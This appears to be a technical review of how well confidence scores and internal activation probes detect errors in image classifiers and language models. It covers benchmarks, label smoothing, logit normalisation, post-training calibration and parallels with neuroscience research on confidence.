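The final hidden state also determines the prompt, at least in theory. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, with probability 1, two different prompts produce different final hidden states at the last position. The proof covers transformers with smooth components that start from random weights and train for a finite number of gradient steps. It doesn't cover rounding to low precision, but they found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six language models.

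If the model adds no randomness, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the prompt from the final hidden state, run the model again and read off any activation at any layer. The claim that a signal can't be recovered from the final layer can therefore only be true relative to a particular kind of predictor, trained on a particular amount of data.

### What a simple readout can find

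The containment argument applies to the best possible predictor, and a linear probe is usually far from the best possible. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and $g$ is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Its right answers have $g = 4$ or $g = -4$, and its wrong answers have $g = 1$ or $g = -1$, all equally often. Max-softmax confidence is 0.98 for right answers and 0.73 for wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. A linear probe on $g$ can only rank the answers by $g$ or by its reverse, which puts the right answers at both ends and the wrong ones in the middle. The probe's AUROC is therefore 0.5, even though $g$ contains everything the baseline uses.

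Now suppose that a later step of the model computes the size of the gap, $|g|$, and stores it as a separate number. A linear probe on that number has an AUROC of 1. The model has added no information in the sense of the data processing inequality, but it has put the information in a form that a linear probe can use. Xu and colleagues define a measure for this. Choose a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ for the lowest average log loss that any member of the family achieves when it predicts $Y$ from $R$. The usable information is

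$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without seeing $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. In the example, the mutual information with correctness is 1 bit for both $g$ and $|g|$, while the information usable by a linear probe is 0 bits for $g$ and 1 bit for $|g|$. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption: an intercepted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans before and after decoding, but only the decoded version is of any use to a reader.

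A given kind of probe can work better on a middle layer than on the final layer, which reveals something about how the model arranges its information. The readout should be simple, and researchers should fix it before testing it on new questions, because a large enough network could otherwise memorise which states went with wrong answers. Even if a simple probe works on new questions, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Carmichael (2026) says in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that his measure covers what a linear readout can extract, not what the model's computation uses.

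### Confidence as a readout or as an evaluation

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when a person or an animal reports how sure it is of a choice. On a first-order account, the report reads out the same signal that produced the choice, while on a second-order account, a further step evaluates the choice using at least partly different evidence. The review *Metacognition* contrasts a model by Kepecs and Mainen, which equates confidence with the evidence for one choice over another, with work by Yeung and Summerfield, in which processing after the decision is central.

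Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, write both accounts as equations. A stimulus moves left ($d = -1$) or right ($d = 1$). The observer receives a noisy sample $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and chooses right if $x$ is positive. In the first-order model, confidence is the probability that this choice is correct given $x$, which works out as

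$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|x|/\sigma^2}}$$

This equals the max-softmax confidence of a two-option classifier whose logits differ by $2|x|/\sigma^2$. It can never fall below 0.5, because the observer would have chosen the other direction if the sample had favoured it. People often conclude that they have just made a mistake, but a first-order observer can at most be unsure.

Evidence that arrives after the choice removes this limit. With $\sigma = 1$, a sample of 0.3 leads to the choice "right" with a confidence of 0.65. If a second, independent sample of −1.0 then arrives, confidence in that choice drops to 0.20. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model. Their second-order model treats the observer as if rating someone else's choice. One sample determines the choice, and another, correlated with it, informs the confidence. The rater also uses the choice as evidence.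 In one simulation, confidence was about 0.7 even when the rater's own sample favoured neither direction, because the rater knew that the choices were usually right.

The second-order model becomes the first-order model when the decision and confidence samples are equally noisy and perfectly correlated. When they are only partly correlated, the confidence sample may come from a parallel pathway, from the same neurons a moment later, or from a noisy copy of the deciding signal. Fleming and Daw deliberately leave this open, so a good fit to their second-order model doesn't establish a separate process. A well-known behavioural pattern, in which confidence rises with the strength of the evidence on correct choices and falls with it on errors, doesn't establish one either, because all three models produce it.

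Two papers from Google DeepMind apply these ideas to language models. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ask whether the confidence a model states in words is read from its token log-probabilities, which would make it first-order, or is an assessment of how well the answer fits the question. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) argue that a first-order model has no basis for detecting errors, because if it always picks the most likely token, its confidence is by definition highest for the answer it chose.

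A first-order signal, such as maximum softmax confidence, can be a very good error detector as measured by AUROC, even though it gives no reason to prefer a different one-token answer. With four options, a top probability of 0.35 implies that the answer is probably wrong, although no alternative is likelier. For longer answers, a model could also use its own token probabilities to find that it should have said something else, because picking the likeliest token at each step doesn't guarantee the likeliest whole answer. A first token at 0.6 followed by one at 0.5 gives 0.30, while a first token at 0.4 followed by one at 0.9 gives 0.36.

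A lower AUROC than that of the log-probabilities doesn't rule out a second-order process either. When Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and its log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76. Given these figures, the stated confidence could come from a separate, slightly worse evaluation, or it could be a noisy readout of the log-probabilities.

### Which study can test which claim

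| Claim | Comparison it needs | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Better ranking | Both scores on the same new answers | The signal may be the confidence or the logits on another scale, or only the subject |
| Added information | A predictor with confidence and signal against one with confidence alone | The signal may come from the rest of the output distribution |
| Beyond the final layer | The same comparison, with a predictor trained on the final layer added to both sides | A larger or better trained predictor might recover the signal |
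| Separate process | Interventions on the computations behind the signal and the confidence | The intervention may have disturbed something else as well |

A test for added information works only if the confidence-only predictor can fit a curve of any shape. In the example with confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, a predictor that can only rise with confidence would miss the dip at the highest confidence, so the reordered signal would seem to add information. Partial correlation, a common way to remove the effect of confidence, has a similar weakness.

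The final-layer claim also depends on token position. Carmichael's control is a small network trained on last-layer activations at the same position as the signal. A signal read after the model has finished its answer can draw on more layers of computation than the logits that produced the answer. If the control uses only the final layer from before the answer, a positive result may reflect this extra computation, as in Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model.

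Experiments on animals show how to test whether confidence depends on a process separate from the one that makes the choice. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, measured rats' confidence by how long they would wait for a reward after a choice. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, disrupted the link between waiting and confidence but left the accuracy of the choices unchanged. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, applied magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Pulses 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared made waiting times a worse guide to whether the choice was right, with no detectable change in accuracy. Pulses after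 the decision had no such effect.

These results show that the brain needs something for confidence reports that it doesn't need for choices, but this something may be only a readout and not an independent evaluation of the choice. Disconnecting a car's speedometer doesn't change the car's speed, even though the speedometer only displays that speed. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reports evidence that choice and confidence overlap: in monkeys, some of the parietal neurons thought to accumulate evidence for a choice also carry information, shortly before the animal responds, about whether the choice is right.

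In a transformer, computation runs from earlier layers to later ones, so editing the final logits can never change a signal in a middle layer during the same step. That half of the test is therefore trivial. The other half, erasing the internal signal and checking that the output confidence stays the same, can mislead. Suppose a middle layer computes a preliminary confidence and stores a spare copy that no later layer uses. Erasing the copy doesn't change the output confidence, so the copy passes both halves of the test even though the two values come from one calculation. To show that there are two processes, an experiment has to change the steps that produce each value, not only the values themselves.

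## Benchmark comparisons on ordinary questions

Most evidence about error detectors comes from benchmarks, where researchers run a model on a standard set of questions, mark its answers and compute an AUROC or AURC for each detector's scores. The errors are the model's own, and researchers usually don't plant them or select them for high confidence. Max-softmax confidence tends to do fairly well here. On images, few methods beat it consistently. On language tasks, several detectors that use the model's activations do beat it, but most of them are trained on thousands of marked answers, which the baseline doesn't need.

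### Image classifiers

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 study, the baseline mostly did better where the classifier made fewer errors. The three image classifiers got 1.7%, 5% and 21% of the answers wrong, and the AUROC fell as the error rate rose. The part-of-speech taggers followed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.96 on newspaper text (3.7% errors) and 0.89 on tweets (12.6%). Two classifiers of news stories did not, as the one with 2.5% errors had a lower AUROC (0.89) than the one with 7.6% (0.91).

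*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* tested this relationship on a much larger scale, using 523 image classifiers and ImageNet, a large photo benchmark. Within a family of similar networks, accuracy and AUROC tend to be strongly correlated, positively in some families and negatively in others. The best AUROC was 0.885, for a vision transformer (a transformer that takes patches of an image as its tokens). One vision transformer was right on 99% of the 47% of images where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC and could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, although it was more accurate overall than a transformer that could. How well max-softmax confidence detects errors therefore depends on the network, so a new method's lead over it depends partly on which network the researchers chose.

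Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the baseline with methods meant to replace it. These included ConfidNet, which trains an extension of the classifier to estimate the probability of the right class, and DeepGamblers, which changes the training objective so that the classifier also learns a score for abstaining. They tested the methods on six datasets, and also on images with added noise or blur, unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes, and entirely new classes. No published method beat the softmax baselines across this range of tests. One of those baselines averaged the softmax over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and it often did better than the plain softmax.

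Results varied a lot between datasets. On photographs of wild animals, plain max-softmax confidence had an AURC of 0.062, against 0.143 for ConfidNet and 0.101 for DeepGamblers (lower is better). On tissue slides, the baseline did worse than both, with 0.010 against 0.005 for ConfidNet and 0.004 for DeepGamblers. Testing only on tissue slides would therefore have clearly favored the new methods.

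The same benchmark includes a purely internal signal, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. With a vision transformer, its AURC on the animal photographs was 0.188, worse than the 0.086 for max-softmax confidence. It did better on some tests with new classes, such as digits left out of training, where its AURC was 0.124 against 0.147. This makes sense if distance from the training data helps detect unfamiliar inputs but does little to detect mistakes on familiar ones.

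Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because it rewards a method for preventing errors as well as for detecting them. That makes their table harder to read as evidence about ranking. On two sets of small photographs, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout baseline but a worse AURC, because training with dropout had made the baseline's classifier more accurate.

Jaeger and colleagues also measured how much rounding probabilities near 1 can lower the baseline's score. On one photograph set, a vision transformer's max-softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.949 with the softmax computed in 64 bits, 0.859 in the usual 32 bits and 0.693 in 16 bits. At 32 bits, rounding affected 82% of the images. A study that compares an internal signal with a 32-bit baseline could therefore report a lead of 0.09 AUROC that comes from the number format alone. The problem is worst for accurate, confident networks.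 They recommend computing the softmax in 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature first.

### A vision-language model in the dark

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models that take an image and reply in text. Each model identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous repeated the test after damaging the photographs in six ways, including blur, glare, heavy compression and low light, at three levels of severity. The confidence score was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Ferdous calls this "internal" confidence to distinguish it from the confidence the model states in words, but it uses only the output probabilities, so it is not a signal from inside the model.

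The score did well on most of the test. On clean images, it had an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen2-VL-2B, while the model's stated confidence, which barely moved from 0.9, had an AUROC of 0.49. However, the model got only one of the 100 clean images wrong, so the score's AUROC is just the share of right answers that scored higher than that one wrong answer, about 91 out of 99. Ferdous gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97, found by resampling the images, but resampling one error can't show how a different error would have scored. The AUROC of 0.91 under severe glare is better evidence because the model made about 13 errors there.

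In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22% and its AUROC to 0.62, with an interval that includes 0.5. The AUROC of SmolVLM, the other model, fell from 0.77 to 0.54. Random guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so Qwen2-VL may have been guessing. If so, its answers all had the same chance of being right and there was nothing to rank, so the low AUROC does not clearly show a flaw in the score. Qwen2-VL's average confidence fell by only 0.057 while its accuracy fell by 0.77, which is a more serious problem. An engineer who set a confidence threshold on clean images would still have accepted many of the model's guesses.

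### Language models and untrained scores

Plaut and colleagues measured maximum softmax confidence at the answer letter for 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two versions of the prompt. The average AUROC for distinguishing correct from wrong answers ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly.

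| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of max-softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.599 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Plaut and colleagues expect AUROC to keep improving as models become more capable. Accuracy isn't the whole explanation, since SOLAR answered more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B but had a much lower AUROC. The scoring slightly favours the baseline, because if a program could not find an answer letter in the reply, Plaut and colleagues marked the answer wrong and set its confidence to zero, which counts as a perfectly detected error. This happened mainly with weak models such as Falcon 7B, whose AUROC was still close to chance.

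They also tried the largest logit in place of the largest probability, which tests directly whether the overall size of the logits helps to predict errors. It generally didn't help. The largest logit had a lower AUROC than the largest probability for ten of the twelve models where they could compute both. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC was 0.726 with the logit and 0.817 with the probability.

More recent measurements don't continue the upward trend, though they use a different score. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) reports the AUROC of mean token probability for four newer models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It was 0.73 for Qwen3 1.7B, 0.74 and 0.70 for two versions of Qwen3 4B, and 0.65 for gpt-oss-20B, the largest of the four. These models could write up to 12,000 tokens per question, so averaging across tokens may affect the AUROC more than the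 model's ability does.

The LM-Polygraph benchmark covers longer answers. Vashurin and colleagues assembled 29 scores and eleven tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking in four languages. The scores range from the probability of the whole output to methods that sample several answers and measure how much they differ. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the samples by meaning before measuring their spread, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer. Vashurin and colleagues write that simple scores based on token probabilities often perform about as well as methods that need far more computation. Only four of the 29 scores need training data, mainly to model typical inputs, so the benchmark mostly compares untrained scores.

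*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) found that softmax confidence, measured as the probability of the top token, outperformed an untrained internal score on 400 factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.689. The internal score uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set, each with its own direction in the residual stream. Harshavardhan proposes that an uncertain model activates features that oppose each other. For each question, the paper takes the 50 most active features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The score is the 5th percentile of these similarities.

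The choice of questions may have widened that gap. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each question and kept 200 questions where the first words of the answers varied a lot and 200 where they varied little. This removed the questions in between and left two groups that differ in the spread of the model's output, which is close to what softmax confidence measures. But he had picked layer 10 because rivalry there differed most between these two groups, which could have raised the internal score. The difference was statistically significant only at layers 0 and 12.

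Harshavardhan also pushed the activations along the line between two rival features. This changed the model's output on 20% of prompts, compared with 14% for a random direction. The result is only weak evidence that rivalry itself matters, because a direction built from any two features the model uses might have more effect than a random one. Pairs of non-rival features would have been a better control. He did not test whether rivalry improves a prediction that already uses softmax confidence, so the rivalry score could still add some information despite its lower AUROC.

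### Detectors trained on marked answers

The internal signals with the highest AUROCs all come from detectors trained on right and wrong answers. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, measured how widely each attention head spreads its attention. An attention head is a unit that decides how much weight to give to each earlier token. If the weights are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the measure is

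$$H = -\log \sum_j a_j^2$$

With four tokens weighted 0.25 each, $H$ is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If one token has a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, $H$ is 0.17. Ostmeier and colleagues averaged $H$ over a section of the text, such as the answer, to get one number per head. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the answer was right.

The study of head entropy used 50,000 marked answers from each of three datasets: general trivia, questions that require combining facts from several passages, and medical exam questions. It reports an average AUROC of 0.88 for head entropy across five models, and a lead of 0.07 to 0.21 over the best untrained scores, which included average token probability and average token entropy. The appendix also shows a smaller lead, 0.72 against 0.68, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama on the medical questions. Head entropy led other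 trained detectors by only about 0.02 on average. Lookback Lens, a trained detector that uses the share of attention going to the prompt rather than to the new text, matched it to two decimal places on the two Llama models.

A detector can do well on such a test without assessing the answer. When Ostmeier and colleagues used only the attention over the question, before the model had written anything, the average AUROC was still 0.74, nearly two-thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to the full detector's 0.88. The model may already have begun computing an answer by then, but the detector may also have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

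The marking could also have helped the detector. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so a correct option in different words counted as wrong. Qwen3 8B scored 39% on the medical questions, below the 43% of a much smaller Llama model. Head entropy detected the Qwen answers marked wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. If many of those answers were correct but worded differently, the detector may have learned to recognise the wording. However, head entropy also kept its lead when Ostmeier and colleagues accepted partial word overlap as a match.

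Ghasemabadi and Niu's detector, Gnosis, is larger, with about 5 million trained parameters. It reads the final layer's hidden states at every token, along with the attention maps of every layer, and compresses both into a single estimate that the answer is right. The training set had about 14,000 maths problems, with two answers each, and 40,000 trivia questions with one answer each. A program marked them against the known solutions. The main output-side comparisons, logit entropy and mean token probability, had no training at all. The study also includes a trained probe that sees only the hidden state at the final answer token. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3 1.7B:

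| Test | Logit entropy (untrained) | Final-token probe (trained) | Gnosis (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Trivia | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Gnosis outperforms logit entropy by 0.16, 0.23 and 0.07 on the three tests. The smallest lead is on MMLU-Pro, the only test whose kind of question was not in the training data. On MMLU-Pro, the trained probe does worse than the untrained score, so access to activations does not guarantee a better ranking, even with many labels.

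The source of Gnosis's advantage is unclear. On trivia, the part that reads hidden states did nearly as well alone as the full detector. Those states come from the final layer, so a detector trained the same way on the whole sequence of output distributions might have done just as well, but Ghasemabadi and Niu did not train one.

They also used a detector trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge answers by larger models in the same family. On maths answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, it had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a detector trained on that model itself. If the small model takes the larger model's answer as input, as reward models normally do, then most of the performance doesn't depend on the larger model's activations, and the detector would be closer to a separate check of the answer than to a measure of the larger model's confidence.

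### Giving the baseline the same labels

An engineer who already has answers marked right or wrong can reasonably compare a trained detector with an untrained score to decide whether to use those labels. But this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the activations, because the detector's lead comes from both the activations and the labels. Labels can improve even a single confidence number, as in the earlier example where reordering three confidence levels raised the AUROC.

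A fair comparison trains two detectors on the same set of answers, each labeled right or wrong. The first uses only features of the model's output, such as the top probability, the entropy, the energy, the gap between the two largest logits, and the lowest and average token probabilities. The second uses those features plus the internal signal.

Of the three studies of trained detectors, *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. MICE predicts whether a language model has written a correct tool call, which is a command to an outside program, such as a request to delete a file. It applies the model's final matrix to each intermediate layer to see what text the model would have produced there, then measures how similar each of these drafts is to the final output, using a separate language model. A classifier takes these similarities and the raw confidence,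 which is the product of the token probabilities, excluding formatting tokens. The training set had 1,500 marked calls, 30 for each of 50 tools, and a call counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

Subramani and colleagues report calibration and a measure of usefulness, not AUROC. A correct call earns 1 point, refusing to call earns 0, and a wrong call loses points, with the number depending on the level of risk. If a wrong call loses 9 points, calling has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.9, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. They averaged the score per question over all levels of risk. The average therefore depends on calibration as well as ranking, and raw confidence does badly on it because the models are overconfident.

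They also trained classifiers on the raw confidence alone. The table compares one of these with two versions of MICE, one using logistic regression and one using a random forest, which averages many decision trees:

| Model | Confidence alone, logistic regression | MICE, logistic regression | MICE, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
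| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.095 |

For Llama 3 8B, untrained raw confidence scored about zero. Training on labels raised the score to 0.120, and adding the similarities between layers raised it to 0.144 at best. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore came from the labels, without using information from inside the model. The remaining gain is not negligible, and it was larger relative to the baseline for the other two models.

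The choice of classifier can distort even this kind of comparison. A random forest trained on confidence alone scored only 0.003 for Llama 3 8B, probably because its deep trees memorised the training examples. Comparing it with the random forest that used the layers would have put the layers' contribution at 0.141 instead of 0.024. The baseline should therefore use the classifier that performs best on separate validation data. The number of labels also matters. With 150 or fewer labelled calls, a smooth curve fitted to confidence alone did better than MICE, but with 300 the MICE random forest did better.

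MICE's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tools. When Subramani and colleagues held each of the 50 tools out of training in turn and tested on it, the random forest's score for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.144 to 0.096. The curve fitted to confidence alone scored 0.118, though its training data included every tool. MICE may have learned which tools the model tends to misuse, or what a good sequence of drafts looks like for each tool. Either would improve the score on familiar tools without providing a general sign that a call is wrong. A study could separate these explanations by giving the output-side detector the name of the tool used in each call and checking whether the layers still improve the score.

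## How training changes the ranking, and repairs from the output alone

An internal signal can also beat max-softmax confidence because training has made the confidence worse at ranking the model's errors. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which has the worst AUROC of the 523 image classifiers described earlier, seems to be an example. A score computed from its logits can rank its errors much better than its top probability does, without access to earlier layers.

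### Label smoothing

Ordinary cross-entropy training gives the right class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, takes a share $\alpha$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With four classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the right class's target falls to 0.925 and the others rise to 0.025.

Label smoothing would leave the ranking unchanged if the model fitted the smoothed targets perfectly. An answer whose true chance of being right is $\eta$ would then get a confidence of $(1-\alpha)\eta + \alpha/K$, which always rises with $\eta$. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) traces the harm to examples that the model fits badly.

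Their argument compares the gradients of the two losses, which determine how each training step moves the logits. Write $p_k$ for the model's probability for class $k$, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The gradients with respect to the logit $z_k$ are

$$\text{cross-entropy: } p_k - y_k \qquad\qquad \text{label smoothing: } p_k - (1-\alpha)\,y_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of the smoothing:

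$$\alpha\left(y_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient. The $\alpha/K$ part raises every logit equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. This leaves a downward push of size $\alpha$ on the right class's logit. If the model's answer is right, that is the top logit, so the model's confidence falls. If the answer is wrong, the push lowers a competing logit instead, so the wrong answer keeps a bigger lead than under ordinary training.

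Averaged over similar examples, smoothing pushes the top logit down by $\alpha$ times the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model gives two answers a confidence of 0.8 each, but one has a 0.95 chance of being right and the other 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing pushes the first answer's top logit down by 0.095 and the second's by 0.04, so the answer that is more likely to be right loses more confidence.

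This argument describes single steps on training examples, and the finished model could behave differently on new ones. Xia and colleagues therefore compared the top logits of right and wrong answers that had similar confidence on new images. The wrong answers had higher top logits in the smoothed network, as expected, while the two groups looked roughly alike under plain cross-entropy.

To measure the cost, they trained networks from scratch and varied only $\alpha$. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered everything. But when the networks could answer only as many images as would keep errors at 1%, the smoothed ones had to reject nearly all of them. In another test they mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on, and accepted the most confident 10% of answers (9,088 images). These are the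 errors among the accepted answers:

| Smoothing $\alpha$ | ResNet-50 | ViT-S-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 125 (1.4%) |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 260 (2.9%) |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 357 (3.9%) |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 548 (6.0%) |

Most of the extra errors came from the sketches, the images the networks fit worst, which is consistent with the explanation. The AURC also got worse in small tests on film reviews and customer records. The effect was weaker on customer records, possibly because simple data leave fewer badly fitted examples.

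Label smoothing may explain some of the odd results among the 523 classifiers. The public training code for EfficientNet-V2 uses it, as does the code for several other accurate networks that rank their errors badly. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because these networks differ in many other ways. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, may also contribute.

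### Logit normalisation

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, looked for a better score that uses only the logits of an already trained classifier. The one that worked best subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from each logit, then divides the largest result by the overall size of the logits:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \bar z)}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

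The number $p$ controls how strongly the largest logits dominate that overall size. Cattelan and Silva tried whole numbers up to 10 and kept the one with the best AURC on a set of labelled images. Fewer than 500 images were enough for ImageNet. The adjustment reranks the model's answers without changing them.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes. On one image, the top logit is 7 and the other 999 are 0. On a second image, the top two logits are 9 and 8.5, and the other 998 are 0.

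| Image | Max-softmax confidence | Normalised score ($p = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| One clear winner | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Close rival | 0.58 | 0.89 |

In the first image, no other class comes close to the top one, but the 999 other tiny probabilities add up to 48%. Max-softmax confidence therefore ranks it below the image where the model nearly chose another class. The normalised score is mostly unaffected by the long tail of unlikely classes, because raising numbers near zero to the fifth power makes them negligible. A low temperature has a similar effect. Label smoothing deliberately creates such a tail by giving every class a small target probability.

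For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation increased the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874. With the normalised score, the network reached a 2% error rate while answering 55% of the images, whereas with max-softmax confidence it could not reach even 5%. The plain gap between the two largest logits, which needs no labels or tuning, had an AUROC of 0.860.

Normalisation doesn't always help. It lowered the AUROC of VGG16, an older network, from 0.866 to 0.855, so Cattelan and Silva advise keeping max-softmax confidence wherever a test on labelled data shows no gain. They found a worthwhile gain for 58 of 84 ImageNet classifiers. When they used the better score for each classifier, its accuracy almost entirely determined its AURC, and no accurate network still had a strangely poor ranking. The gains also lasted on new data. On moderately damaged images, normalisation raised the share that a ResNet-50 could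 answer at its original accuracy from 52.3% to 58.6%.

The networks that improved most were underconfident, although Cattelan and Silva had expected to be correcting overconfidence. This is compatible with Xia and colleagues' description of label smoothing as a cause of overconfidence, because a smoothed network can have probabilities that are too low on average and still be too confident on its errors relative to its right answers. Calibrating the network doesn't fix this relative overconfidence. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the temperature that best fitted the probabilities to the labels gave an AUROC of 0.811, while one chosen for its ranking gave 0.861.

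When Xia and colleagues applied normalisation to their own networks, it greatly improved the smoothed ones and did little for the others. They attribute the improvement to wrong answers having higher top logits, because a higher top logit lowers the normalised score for the same softmax confidence. Their proof assumes that every logit rises by the same amount, a change that subtracting the average would cancel. In practice the score still falls, because only the few largest logits rise, while the rest stay near zero. In one street scene, however, a large patch of wrongly labelled pixels kept its high confidence regardless of smoothing or normalisation.

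Subtracting one logit from another raises EfficientNet-V2-XL's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86, so the low AUROC of max-softmax confidence did not show that a detector needed the model's internal layers. Anyone who can see all 1,000 probabilities can compute the normalised score without the logits, because log-probabilities differ from logits only by a shared constant, which subtracting the average removes.

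The repair depends on having many classes. With two options, the centred logits are always equal and opposite, so every question gets the same score, $2^{-1/p}$, and the AUROC is 0.5. The repair may also help little on four-option questions, where there is hardly any tail to remove. For a language model, a fair output-side baseline could add a tuned temperature to the scores listed earlier.

### What post-training does to answer probabilities

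Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, using cross-entropy loss. They then post-train it, usually with instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies) and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

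Training on rewards doesn't encourage accurate probabilities the way cross-entropy does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and option A has a 0.6 chance of being right and option B 0.4. A model that picks A 60% of the time earns 0.52 points on average, while one that always picks A earns 0.60. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 1.

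Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With two options, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in expected reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta = 0.2$, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.80 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.998, so the confidences are no longer calibrated but keep their order. If people also reward a confident tone or agreement with their own views, the reward no longer depends only on correctness, and the order can change as well.

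Early reports that RLHF harms calibration came from Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites both for the view that RLHF "collapses" the output distribution. The paper also compared Llama 2 before and after chat training and found that rewording the questions did little to improve the base model's calibration. It interprets this as a sign that the base model already handles different wordings well and that post-training may overfit to particular ones.

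More recent measurements also show that instruction tuning worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%, and the chat format added another 2.7% to the error. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) finds that tuning also sharpens the models' answer distributions. The entropy of a Qwen model's answers on MMLU fell from 0.430 to 0.131 after tuning. On an easy science test, a tuned Llama model was more confident than its base version, but accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Part of the confidence may depend on who gives the answer, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from the user.

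The training method seems to matter more than the human feedback. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B on ordinary task labels. Supervised training with cross-entropy produced well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, both made calibration worse. The rejected replies in the preference training were randomly chosen wrong labels or empty text, so no person judged the replies.

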